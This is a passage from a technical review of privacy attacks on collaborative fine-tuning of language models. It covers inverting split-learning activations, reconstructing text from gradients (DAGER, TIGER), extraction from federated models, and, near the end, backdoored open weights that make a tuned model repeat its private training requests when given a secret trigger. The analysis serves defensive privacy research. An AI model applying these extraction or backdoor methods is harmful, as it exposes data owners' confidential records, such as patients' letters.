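In a test of how far the weights can move before the attack fails, the data owner trained its layers on programming tasks before the split fine-tuning began. After 24,000 steps, the size of the LoRA update had grown from 19.6 to 32.9, but BiSR still scored 95, compared with 93 without the extra training. BiSR also scored 96 when it used the original LLaMA2 weights to attack Vicuna, a chat model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA2.

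These are good tests of ordinary fine-tuning, but the size of a LoRA update does not show directly how much the activations have changed. Running the same attack with the original and the fine-tuned weights is a more direct test. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, split after the sixth of its 12 layers. An attacker with the original head recovered 97.4% of the tokens, and one with the fine-tuned head recovered 98.3%. The gap was much larger for complete 32-token passages. The attacker recovered 38% of them with the original head and 59% with the fine-tuned one. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 128 short passages, so the gap might be wider after longer training.

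The premise may not hold for every kind of model. Chen and colleagues attacked an image classifier in a similar way and found that the inversion model became significantly worse as fine-tuning continued. RoBERTa-large, a language model of similar size, showed no notable change after two passes through its training data. Even where fine-tuning would normally satisfy the premise, some defences deliberately move the weights away from the original.

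### Whether recovering the labels recovers the input

The second premise is that someone who recovers the labels also recovers the input. This holds in ordinary language-model training, because the labels are the input text without its first token.

If the trainer computes the loss only on the answers in instruction data, the requests have no labels. Gradient matching then recovers only the answers, and the attacker needs the activations to recover the requests. The requests are still exposed, because the data owner sends activations for every token.

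TAG, an older attack that uses only gradients, scored between 74 and 85 in Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaMA2. Their table also shows that gradient matching helps most when the inversion model does badly, as with code.

*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measures the gradients' contribution more carefully. The attacker is an outside observer who sees the messages between the two parties but has neither the labels nor the weights of the server's layers. The attacker uses 32 public Wikipedia passages to fit a linear map from activations to embeddings. For each position, the attack lists the 32 likeliest tokens, runs them through the original head, and keeps those whose activations best match the observed ones. A second version replaces half the tokens on each list with ones chosen using the gradient at the previous position.

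The attack recovered 94.2% of tokens without gradients and 97.4% with them. When Politis and Pappas used gradients from a different passage, the improvement disappeared, which confirms that it came from the information in the gradients.

With the gain of three percentage points in token accuracy, the share of passages that the attacker recovered without a single error rose from 14% to 38%, because small differences in accuracy compound over a passage. If errors were independent, an attacker who got 94.2% of tokens right would recover 0.942³², or about 15%, of 32-token passages perfectly, and one who got 97.4% right would recover about 43%. For a data owner who worries about names and diagnoses, the gradients make a modest difference, because the activations already reveal most of the words. The gradients matter more when every token has to be right, as in a password or an account number.

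### Recovering prompts and answers from the finished model

When the data owner uses the finished model, the model owner receives activations but no gradients. However, there is now more to steal, since each exchange contains a new prompt and a new answer. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, developed an attack called PIDI for this situation. (They also propose a defence, ADMI.)

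For its first guess at the prompt, PIDI trains an inversion model as BiSR does, with 50 auxiliary samples. For the answer, it feeds the body's output into the original tail and reads off the predicted tokens. This works because when the finished model writes an answer, the data owner's tail selects each token from the body's output, and the original tail will usually select the same token if it behaves similarly. During training, the same method would only produce the model's prediction of the next token, which might differ from the private text.

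This second method needs no auxiliary data and hardly any computation. Gu and colleagues measured its success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. On its own, the original tail recovered the answers with scores between 0.47 and 0.86, but it recovered almost nothing of the prompts.

PIDI then refines the whole text by matching activations. Searching over the whole text at once gets harder as the text gets longer. If each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, the attacker must adjust about 4 million numbers together to recover a 1,000-token text. An error near the beginning also changes many later activations, and the search may change correct tokens to compensate.

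PIDI deals with this by dividing the text into patches of 50 tokens. The activations of the first patch depend only on the tokens in that patch, so the attacker can recover those tokens without knowing the rest of the text. It then holds them fixed while recovering the next 50, and continues this way to the end of the text. A final search adjusts all the tokens together. Longer patches reduced the accuracy for prompts, and shorter ones made the attack much slower.

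Gu and colleagues gave the data owner the first four and last four layers of three open models and attacked 200 texts from each dataset. Each cell in the table shows PIDI's BLEU score, averaged over prompts and answers, followed by BiSR's score.

| Private text | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company filings | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.55 |
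| Medical questions | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.71 |
| General instructions | 0.88 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.67 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BiSR, which had to run without gradient matching because there are no gradients at this stage, but it shows that an attack designed for training is much weaker afterwards. These scores can't be compared with BiSR's ROUGE-L results because BLEU is a stricter measure of matching word sequences.

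Patching accounts for part of PIDI's lead. When Gu and colleagues started from the same first guess but searched over the whole text at once, the score was lower in eight of the nine cases, all except the smallest model on medical questions. For general instructions on Llama 3 8B, for instance, it was 0.78 instead of 0.93. Accuracy fell significantly with text length without patching, but stayed stable with it.

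For one model and dataset, PIDI scored 0.95 when the data owner held three layers at each end, and 0.73 when it held six at each end. On the medical questions with Llama 3.2 3B, PIDI scored 0.77 out of 1 for recovering names and other specific items, while a random baseline scored 0.08. So the attack recovers much more than the standard wording of a medical text.

PIDI's main limitation is that Gu and colleagues drew its 50 auxiliary samples at random from the data owner's training set. A model owner would not normally have these samples. With fewer samples, the first guess for the prompt became worse, but the final result stayed fairly stable as long as the attacker had at least a few. Gu and colleagues did not report a test with samples from another field.

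### The evidence that split learning preserves privacy

Yao and Li reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, which appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Big Data*. Their model owner, like Chen and colleagues', is honest-but-curious and knows the original weights of the head, but it has no auxiliary data and uses only the activations.

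Yao and Li adapted UnSplit, an attack that Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) had developed for image classifiers. The original UnSplit needs only the architecture of the data owner's layers. It starts with a random input *x*′ and random weights θ, and adjusts them in turn to minimise the mean squared difference between head_θ(*x*′) and the observed activations. For language models, Yao and Li started from the original weights instead of random ones, and they searched for embeddings, which they then converted to the nearest tokens.

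The table shows the percentage of tokens that the attack recovered from Wikipedia articles when the data owner held only one transformer layer and trained all of its weights.

| Model | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6 | 0.4 |
| OPT | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 36.1 | 0.9 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7 | 1.2 |

In the first iteration, the data owner has not yet updated its weights, so the model owner knows them exactly. Even then, Yao and Li considered the attack effective only on GPT-2, where it stopped working when the data owner held four layers. After a single update, it failed on every model. It still failed with different attack settings and on two other datasets, and LoRA raised the figure for GPT-2 only to 11.7%. Yao and Li concluded that split learning can preserve privacy when people fine-tune language models.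 As a precaution, they advise data owners to use public text for the first iteration.

Yao and Li give several reasons why an attacker may fail to recover the text. Dropout makes the head's output partly random, which prevents the attacker from recovering the head's weights. The attacker also has more weights to guess in a large model and more tokens to guess in a long text. More fundamentally, they argue that different inputs can lead to the same activations, so an attacker may find text that matches the activations perfectly but is still wrong.

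The last explanation is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of input. The proof covers texts, which are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. UnSplit searches over all possible vectors, most of which don't correspond to any token, and changes the weights as it searches. It may well find a combination of incorrect vectors and weights that fits. This is a problem with the search, and an attacker can avoid it by testing only real tokens or by starting near the right answer.

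The failure in the second iteration is also weak evidence about whether the weights stay close to the original. When training all the weights, Yao and Li used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.000005. The first AdamW update changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, so after it the head is almost identical to the one the model owner knows. When they switched dropout off, the attack recovered over 80% of tokens on GPT-2 in the second iteration too. Dropout therefore seems to be an important part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because it made little difference in the first iteration.

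Text length also had a large effect. Yao and Li normally used texts of 1,024 tokens. When they repeated the second-iteration test on GPT-2 with shorter texts, the attack recovered over 80% of tokens at a length of 128 but less than 1% at 256. So even their attack worked after the first iteration when the texts were short. Many instructions and answers are shorter than 128 tokens, and PIDI's patches are one way to break a long text into pieces of that size.

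Some reconstructions counted as failures still reveal part of the text. One example, with 11.7% of tokens correct, is mostly nonsense but includes "Oerlikon light AA guns" and "Caradoc", the name of the ship that the article describes. If the text were a medical record, a name and one or two technical terms might be enough to cause harm.

### Whether the attacker needs similar data

The main disagreement is about which attacks to consider. Yao and Li exclude attacks that train an inversion model, because they assume the attacker would need text similar to the private data. They consider it unrealistic for the attacker to have such text, since the data stays with its owner. They add that if the model owner already knew similar text, privacy would already have been lost.

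A model owner may have thousands of published case reports written in the same style as a hospital's letters and still know nothing about the hospital's patients. Similar text can still help an attacker a great deal. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas fitted a separate linear decoder to each of three kinds of text. The decoders recovered every token of a set of artificial clinical notes, compared with 65% for computer code and 63% for Wikipedia. The notes came from fixed templates, so real letters would be harder to recover, but organisations that use standard forms may be more exposed than others.

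Chen and colleagues' results contradict the assumption more directly. With altered news articles as auxiliary data, BiSR scored 96 on maths problems and 93 on programming tasks. A company that trains language models has far more varied text than those articles. Yao and Li's objection is stronger against PIDI's results for prompts, because PIDI's auxiliary samples came from the private dataset. The objection doesn't apply to PIDI's method for answers, which uses only the original tail.

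Gu and colleagues also tested a search that starts from a random guess and uses no auxiliary data. It scored between 0.002 and 0.31, so Yao and Li were right that this type of attack mostly fails on language models. But their conclusion about split learning as a whole does not follow, because an attacker can start from a better guess.

A later study from Li's research group also moved away from UnSplit's approach. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, examined Stable Diffusion, which generates images. They too doubted that an attacker would have suitable auxiliary data. But they pointed out that the server knows the original weights and can use them in place of the client's current weights, rather than reconstructing the current ones. They found a significantly higher risk of leakage than with conventional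 image models, partly because Stable Diffusion's design requires the client to send the output of several layers.

Yao and Li's advice to use public text for the first iteration would probably do little against BiSR. It works only if one update makes the original weights useless to an attacker, but BiSR still worked after the data owner had trained its layers for 24,000 additional steps.

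## What returned weight updates and the finished model reveal about the data

In federated learning and offsite-tuning, the data owner returns trained weights, or changes to weights, instead of activations. If the batch of text is small, the model owner can often recover nearly every word from these changes, even though each change adds up contributions from every token in the text.

The data owner might return the gradient of a single batch, an update accumulated over many training steps, or the fully trained layers of an offsite-tuning adapter. Almost all successful reconstructions of training data are from single-batch gradients. The model owner can also try to extract training text from the finished model, however it was trained.

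### Why a gradient contains its inputs

A linear layer multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give an output *y* = *Wx*. Let δ be the error vector, which describes how the loss would change if each number in *y* rose slightly. If the weight in row *j* and column *k* rises by a small amount, *y*ⱼ rises by *x*ₖ times that amount, so the gradient for that weight is δⱼ*x*ₖ. For the whole matrix this is the product δ*x*ᵀ. In a batch of *b* tokens, the contributions add up:

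∂*L*/∂*W* = δ₁*x*₁ᵀ + δ₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + δ_b*x*_bᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so it lies in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums. If there are fewer tokens than numbers in each input vector, and no error vector is a weighted sum of the others, every input also lies in the span of the rows.

For example, suppose each input vector has three numbers, and the private text consists of "fever", with the vector (1, 0, 2), and "cough", with the vector (0, 1, 1). If the error vectors are (1, −1) and (2, 1), the gradient has these two rows:

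- 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 4)
- −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1)

The model owner sees only the results, (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1). In both, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, and the same is true of every vector in their span. The model owner can now test each word in the vocabulary against this rule without knowing the error vectors. "Rash", with the vector (1, 1, 0), and "asthma", with (0, 2, 1), fail, while "fever" and "cough" pass, so the model owner has found both words.

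If the text had a third word whose vector broke the rule, the span would usually fill the whole three-dimensional space, and every word would pass. The number of tokens therefore has to be smaller than the length of the vectors, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Below that limit, a wrong token is extremely unlikely to pass.

### Recovering a batch of text from its gradient

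*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) bases an attack on this test. The attack needs the model's current weights and the gradients of its first two attention layers, but no auxiliary data.

Each input to the first attention layer depends only on a single token and, in some models, its position, so DAGER can run every token in the vocabulary through the test separately and keep those that pass. To find their order, it uses the second attention layer, where the input at each position also depends on the earlier tokens. DAGER takes a possible first token, adds each of the remaining candidates in turn, and keeps the combinations whose second-layer vectors lie in the span of the second layer's gradient. It repeats this until it can't extend the text. In one experiment with 32 texts and 391 tokens, the first-layer check cut GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible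 opening tokens, and the second-layer check left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The table shows the average ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap of individual words on a 100-point scale.

| Model and text | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, example sentences from linguistics (CoLA) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-2, film reviews (SST-2) | 100 | 100 | 93 | 14 |
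| GPT-2, film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 100 | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The scores for word pairs were almost as high, so DAGER recovered the order as well as the words. The scores collapsed on GPT-2 because of the limit on the number of tokens. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so larger batches can be recovered from their gradients. Most of the texts were single sentences, though, and longer texts reach the limit in smaller batches. If an instruction and its answer total 200 tokens, a batch of 20 has 4,000 tokens, close to the limit set by LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

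These tests used classification, in which each text has just one label. Errors flow back through the attention layers to tokens that have no label of their own, so someone who trains on instruction data shouldn't expect the requests to stay hidden just because the loss is counted only on the answers.

Small numerical errors can make the right tokens fail *DAGER*'s yes-or-no test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), one of several successors, addresses this by starting from random embeddings and adjusting them until the resulting vectors are as close as possible to the gradient's span in each of the first 15 layers. It then picks the vocabulary token nearest to each embedding. On 16-token passages with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, TIGER scored 99 on single passages and 92 on batches of eight, compared with 94 and 86 for DAGER.

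The difference was much larger when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in a common 16-bit format. For batches of four, their attack scored 94.5 and DAGER scored zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 with 16-bit versions of Llama models, so the effect of rounding may depend on the model and on which numbers the software rounds. TIGER also works with a little added noise. However, it is slow, taking up to 3,000 steps from each of 500 starting points for every token, and it assumes that the attacker knows the number and length of the texts. Another successor, *SOMP* (2026), makes its largest gains on long texts and large batches.

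Wang and Li, from the same research group as Yao and Li, are more sceptical in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. They examined the code of earlier attacks and found that every attack calculated the private gradient with dropout switched off, although real training usually has it on. When they switched dropout on for LAMP, a 2022 attack that searches for text with a matching gradient, the reconstructions became much worse. They concluded that such attacks pose minimal threats to large language models.

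This criticism of the older experiments is fair, but it may not apply to later attacks. The attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) searches for the dropout pattern along with the text, and recovered up to 92.9% of the private data. Wang and Li did not test DAGER, which doesn't search for a matching gradient. Dropout could still interfere with DAGER if it changes the vectors before they enter the attention layer, because the gradient's span would then contain the altered vectors instead of the original ones.

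### Updates that build up over many steps

In practice, a data owner rarely returns the gradient of each batch. It trains for a while and returns the total change in the weights. With plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. If the same *b* tokens appear in every step, the total change in the first attention layer is

*W*_end − *W*_start = −η(ε₁*x*₁ᵀ + ε₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + ε_b*x*_bᵀ)

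where each ε is the sum of one token's error vectors over all the steps. The inputs to this layer stay the same as long as the embeddings do, so extra steps on the same text don't enlarge the span. In the second layer, the inputs change slightly as the first layer learns, and the test becomes approximate.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 16 film-review sentences. DAGER still scored 95 after ten passes through the sentences in groups of four (40 steps), and 96 after 20 passes. The learning rate made more difference. At five times the normal rate, the score after ten passes fell to 84.

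So taking more steps offers little protection, but training on more text should offer a lot. A full fine-tuning run on thousands of examples contains far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so everything passes the span test. The optimiser also matters. AdamW, which many people use for fine-tuning, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the rows of the total change are no longer exact weighted sums of the inputs. A different kind of attack might still work on a full run, but DAGER's results don't demonstrate one.

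A LoRA update contains less information than a full weight change. When the model uses *W* + *BA*, the gradient for *A* is

∂*L*/∂*A* = (*B*ᵀδ₁)*x*₁ᵀ + … + (*B*ᵀδ_b)*x*_bᵀ

Its rows are again weighted sums of the inputs, but there are only *r* of them, where *r* is the rank of the update. If the batch has more than *r* tokens, the rows cover only part of the span, and even the correct tokens will normally fail the test. At a rank of 8, the method works on a single matrix only if the batch has at most 8 tokens.

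Petrov and colleagues recovered text from a LoRA gradient, with a score of about 95 on batches of four sentences, but they set the rank to 256. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B for three passes before the attack, because LoRA normally starts with *B* at zero, which makes the gradient for *A* zero. The attack inverted the gradient of one batch and did not recover a training set from the LoRA update accumulated over those passes.

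Results from other settings do not fill this gap. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies image models. It explains that LoRA makes reconstruction more ambiguous because the attacker sees fewer gradients, but that the attacker can compensate by using a pretrained image generator to steer the search towards realistic pictures. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA fine-tuning that requires tampering with the model first.

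Gradients can also reveal whether a particular record was used in training. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack called ProjRes, which computes a vector for a candidate record and measures its distance from the span of the data owner's gradient. A short distance suggests that the record was in the batch. A single training step puts a record's vector into the span, so the attack works even if the model hasn't memorised anything.

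ProjRes targets small modules that some fine-tuning methods insert between the layers. Jiang and Shen (2026) point out in *FISGuard* that the matrix *A* in LoRA has the same weakness, because it receives the private vectors directly. Their defence is to choose *A* in advance using public data, freeze it, and train only *B*. The gradient for *B* depends on *Ax*, which has only *r* numbers. A modest number of tokens fills that smaller space, so members and non-members both pass the test. In most of their experiments with BERT and GPT-2, this made the attack little better than guessing, while the models performed nearly as well as before. The defence targets this use of the gradients and does not stop the finished model from memorising text.

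### The returned offsite-tuning adapter

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the adapter that a data owner returns in offsite-tuning, so claims about its privacy rest on the design. The only protection Xiao and colleagues require for the data owner is that it need not share its labelled data, which leaves open what the returned layers reveal. The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) states that the approach "ensures privacy", and Shi and colleagues credit their version with "complete client training data privacy". They are right that a model owner cannot run an attack like BiSR if it receives no activations during training, but it still receives the trained layers.

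The model owner knows the original weights of those layers and made the emulator, so it can rebuild the model that the data owner trained. It can then calculate how training on any candidate text would have moved the weights. If the data owner had only a handful of short records and used plain gradient descent, DAGER's test might work on the change in the first attention layer. With a typical dataset of thousands of examples, the model owner would more likely learn whether a particular text was in the data, or what the data is generally about, than recover it word for word. No one has yet run the experiment to measure this leakage, so the absence of attacks isn't evidence that the data is safe.

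Once the adapter is back in the full model, whatever it has memorised may also come out in the model's answers.

### Extracting training text from the finished model

Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text. If it raises the probability of a rare sentence enough, the model will write that sentence when someone prompts it with its first words, and sometimes without any prompt. This is called output leakage, and it can happen even if both owners are honest and nobody sees the gradients.

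Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested whether averaging weight updates from several data owners prevents this. In experiments with Llama models of different sizes, four clients trained a shared model on emails from the energy company Enron over 60 rounds of 200 steps each. No client used the same email twice. After every round, Guo and colleagues gave the shared model the first 80% of each of 100 training emails and compared its continuations with the real endings.

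| Model size (billions of weights) | Average ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | Endings above 0.95 in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 1.5% |
| 13 | 0.19 | 2.0% |

Leakage grew with model size, although going from 8 to 13 billion weights made only a small difference. For the 8-billion-weight model, the share of nearly perfect endings also rose during training, from 0.4% in the first ten rounds to 1.5% in the last ten.

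These percentages are small for an attacker who already has most of the email, but they are averages, and some individual leaks were serious. Guo and colleagues took the 30% of endings that the 8-billion-parameter model reconstructed best and checked them by hand for names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and web links. After 60 rounds, the model correctly recovered 44 of 118 of these details, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. Some may have been easy to guess, for instance because the sender's name appeared earlier in the email.

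A participant who keeps the shared model from each round can do better. Text that the clients have just used should have become more likely, even if it is not yet the model's first choice. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated how much each possible next token's probability had changed since the previous round, and favoured the tokens that had risen:

new score = *p*_now × exp((*p*_now − *p*_before)/τ)

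The constant τ controls the strength of the effect, and the attacker rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose that "Maria" has kept a probability of 0.30 while "Elena" has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. With τ at 0.1, "Maria" scores 0.30 before rescaling and "Elena" scores 0.25 × *e*^1.5, or about 1.12, so the attacker now favours "Elena". Rescoring in this way increased leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model by 13.4% in the paper's results, but by 21.4% according to its introduction. When the model wrote freely from an empty prompt, the increase was about 10%.

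The attacker in this study was another client, who saw only the combined model. A model owner that runs the server may also see each client's separate update, and could then apply the same comparison to one client at a time.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to extract instruction data. Their attacker knows part of a request and wants the answer, or the reverse. Simple prompting often fails because one wrong token leads to more errors in the rest of the answer. Their method looks for places where the answer may have gone wrong, tries alternative continuations, and compares how the fine-tuned model and a base model behave on each. It then selects the continuation most likely to come from the training data. On average, this improved reconstruction by about 10% over simple prompting. Models trained on the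 extracted data also performed about 9% better.

Li, Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is an outside customer who sees the probabilities of the output tokens and may have to use a different base model. The attack works better with the true base model, which the model owner always has in joint fine-tuning. They considered only models whose owners had changed all the weights, so their results may not apply to LoRA or to an offsite-tuning adapter.

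Someone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can also learn about the data without generating any text. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used gradients to select the documents in a large public collection that best matched the change in the weights. They then trained a new model on the selected documents to see how well these could replace the private data. A news classifier reached 65% accuracy with random documents and 80% with the selected ones, compared with an expert benchmark of 88%. In a test with web documents, the selection reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model.

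Morris and colleagues' method shows the model owner what kind of text the data owner used and provides a partial substitute for that text, even if the public collection contains none of the true training data. It did not recover private sentences, so a data owner whose main concern is patient confidentiality may not mind, but one that sells access to a specialised dataset might.

LoRA seems to reduce memorisation, though how much depends on the test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a membership attack that focuses on the tokens the model predicts wrongly. The attack detected 83% of the training records when fine-tuning had changed all of a model's weights, but only 1.5% when the same model was fine-tuned with LoRA. Guo and colleagues also found little leakage from their two smallest models with LoRA at rank 32, but those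 models had barely learned the training text, and the 13-billion-parameter model leaked soon after training began.

In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted far more from LoRA-trained models. Five clients fine-tuned models together on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds. Using only its own documents, one client collected phrases that came just before names, addresses and other personal details, then prompted the shared model with them. The attack recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared in another client's documents but not in the attacker's.

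The figure is high partly because of how Hu and colleagues counted. A name or birthday counted as extracted if any of the model's many answers began with it, even if nothing linked it to a particular person or case, so common names and plausible dates might appear by chance. Still, the study weakens the case for treating LoRA as a privacy measure, because a low detection rate for whole records doesn't rule out leaks of the names and addresses within them.

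### Why secure aggregation does not help a single data owner

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server add up the updates from several clients without seeing any individual update. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, two hospitals might have updates of 5 and 3 and a secret number of 7. They send 12 and −4, neither of which reveals anything on its own, and the server adds them to get the total of 8.

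If there is only one data owner, the total is that owner's update. No other owner's random number can cancel its own, and if it sent a masked update without revealing the mask, the model owner couldn't use it. A hospital gains nothing by splitting its records among several imaginary clients, because the server still receives the sum of that hospital's updates. If there are two data owners and one shares its update with the model owner, the model owner can subtract it from the total to get the other's. Jiang and Shen point out more generally that secure aggregation changes what the server can observe but doesn't change the information in each update.

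Summing the updates from many independent data owners offers some protection, because the sum covers more tokens and is harder to invert. But in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered exact sentences from the combined gradient of several clients, even when that gradient covered up to four times as many tokens as the model's vectors had dimensions.

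The attacker is an honest-but-curious client. It compares the shared model before and after a round to obtain the average gradient, then removes its own contribution. In some models, only tokens that appeared in the text have a gradient in the embedding layer, which gives the attacker a list of words. It uses the model and the gradients to arrange these words into likely sentences, then calculates the gradient each sentence would produce. If a sentence's gradient fits the combined gradient, the attacker accepts the sentence and subtracts its contribution. The remaining gradient comes from fewer sentences, so the attacker can identify more of them.

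In a test with four clients, each contributing 32 short film-review texts, the attack found 51 of the 128 texts in the first pass and another 49 after repeated subtraction. All 100 were exact, and the attack accepted no false sentences. Recovery fell towards zero with much larger sums, and both recovery and accuracy fell with texts of 96 tokens. The full attack works only on one family of model designs, and the smallest amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped it completely.

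Secure aggregation also does not protect the finished model. The attackers in the studies by Guo and Hu saw only the combined model, which is what the protocol is supposed to deliver. A single data owner can get some of the benefit of a larger sum by returning one update after training on all its text, instead of one per batch. This makes exact reconstruction harder, but unlike a cryptographic protocol, it offers no guarantee about what the model owner can work out.

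## Model owners who alter the weights to capture the data

A model owner that follows the protocol can learn only from what the data owner sends and from the finished model. A dishonest one can also alter the weights before handing them over, or send false gradients during training, so that the data owner's training makes the private text easier to recover.

### Why local fine-tuning seems safe

A data owner that receives the weights and trains them on its own machines appears to be in the safest position. The argument has three premises:

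1. The private text never leaves the data owner's machines.
2. The supplied weights are passive. Training changes them only in ways that help the model fit the text.
3. The tuned model gives little away to people who send it prompts.

The first premise can hold throughout, even on a computer with no internet connection. The third premise has some support because ordinary memorisation usually exposes only a small part of the training text.

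The second premise fails. The starting weights influence what a model stores during training, so whoever chooses them can prepare the model to store private records in a form that is easy to retrieve. The evidence for the third premise then does not apply, because it comes from models that nobody had tampered with.

### Backdoored weights that reproduce the training requests

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating requests from their training data. At first, such a model can repeat only the model owner's examples. But after a data owner has fine-tuned it and put it online, the same instruction makes it repeat requests from the data owner's training data.

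This works because the backdoor links the instruction to whatever the model has learned about its training requests, and fine-tuning updates that knowledge. For requests beginning with "Please", Zhang and colleagues compared the words that the tuned model wrote next when given the instruction with the words it had learned to expect there in a user's request. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 for an ordinary model and 0.11 for a backdoored one.

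Zhang and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3, 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the backdoor on 5,000 public examples. Then, acting as the data owner, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from one of two other datasets. One contained general instructions, and the other included questions about finance. Almost none of the requests in the fine-tuning examples had appeared in the backdoor training.

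The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 requests word for word in what Zhang and colleagues call practical settings. The attacker did not know the first words of the private requests, so it tried common ones from public datasets. One of those datasets was the general-instruction collection under attack, which made this test somewhat easier than a real attack.

In the ideal setting, the attacker knew every first word and how many requests began with it. The attacker recovered 94.9% of the requests from the 32-billion-parameter model. This took 200 samples per request, or about a million in total. Larger models generally leaked more.

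Most of the recovery depends on the backdoor. In one comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered 40% of the general requests with the backdoor and 9% without it.

The attacker only has to send prompts and read the answers, without access to the tuned weights or output token probabilities. It must know which service uses its model, but developers often disclose this, and a second hidden response can identify the model if they don't. The attack also worked when the data owner trained with LoRA.

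Zhang and colleagues extracted only the requests. These can be the more sensitive half of instruction data, since a hospital's request to summarise a referral letter contains the letter. Most of the examples they print are single sentences, so a long letter might be harder to recover in full. However, most errors came near the start of a request, and a model that got the start right usually continued correctly.

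### How the defences fared

The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the attack. The "average match" is the share of an extracted text that agrees with a real request, counting from the first word.

| Measure | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the tuned model with a similar instruction | It revealed 27% of requests, compared with 5% for an ordinary model | With a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the probe found only 6%, while the real trigger still recovered 36% |
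| Train for more passes | Extraction generally increased, with smaller gains after seven or eight passes | It made the leak worse |
| Train with differential privacy | The average match fell from 51% to about 1% | Accuracy on maths problems fell from 14% to between 1% and 5% |
| Count the loss only on the answers | The average match fell from 30% to 5% | It does not stop the model from memorising the answers |

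Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence was satisfactory, but they present the last result as a condition for the attack, not as a defence. For a data owner that runs its own training, leaving requests out of the loss is an easy protection. The training software Zhang and colleagues used includes requests by default, so the data owner has to check this setting. Someone might build a different backdoor to extract the answers, but they did not test this.

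This setting protects the requests only because the attacker sees nothing but the finished model. In split fine-tuning, the activations would still reveal them.

How much differential privacy reduces performance is less certain. The maths test used one model on a hard task, and even the unprotected model solved only 14% of the problems. Performance might drop less with other kinds of data.

### Weights that trap individual records

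In earlier work, *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) used a more direct method. They altered a model so that training would write individual records into its weights. Each update adds a scaled copy of the input to a unit's weights, because the gradient contains the input. Normally, the copies from thousands of updates blur together. Feng and Tramèr designed units that respond to very few inputs and switch off after capturing one. Each unit then keeps its copy until the end of training, and the model owner can read it from the tuned weights.

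They tested this on an image classifier and on BERT, a language model from 2018 that they fine-tuned to classify questions. They recovered dozens of training examples, including nearly perfect copies of some sentences. Each trap holds at most one record, so this method recovers a sample of the data, whereas the attack by Zhang and colleagues can recover most of the requests.

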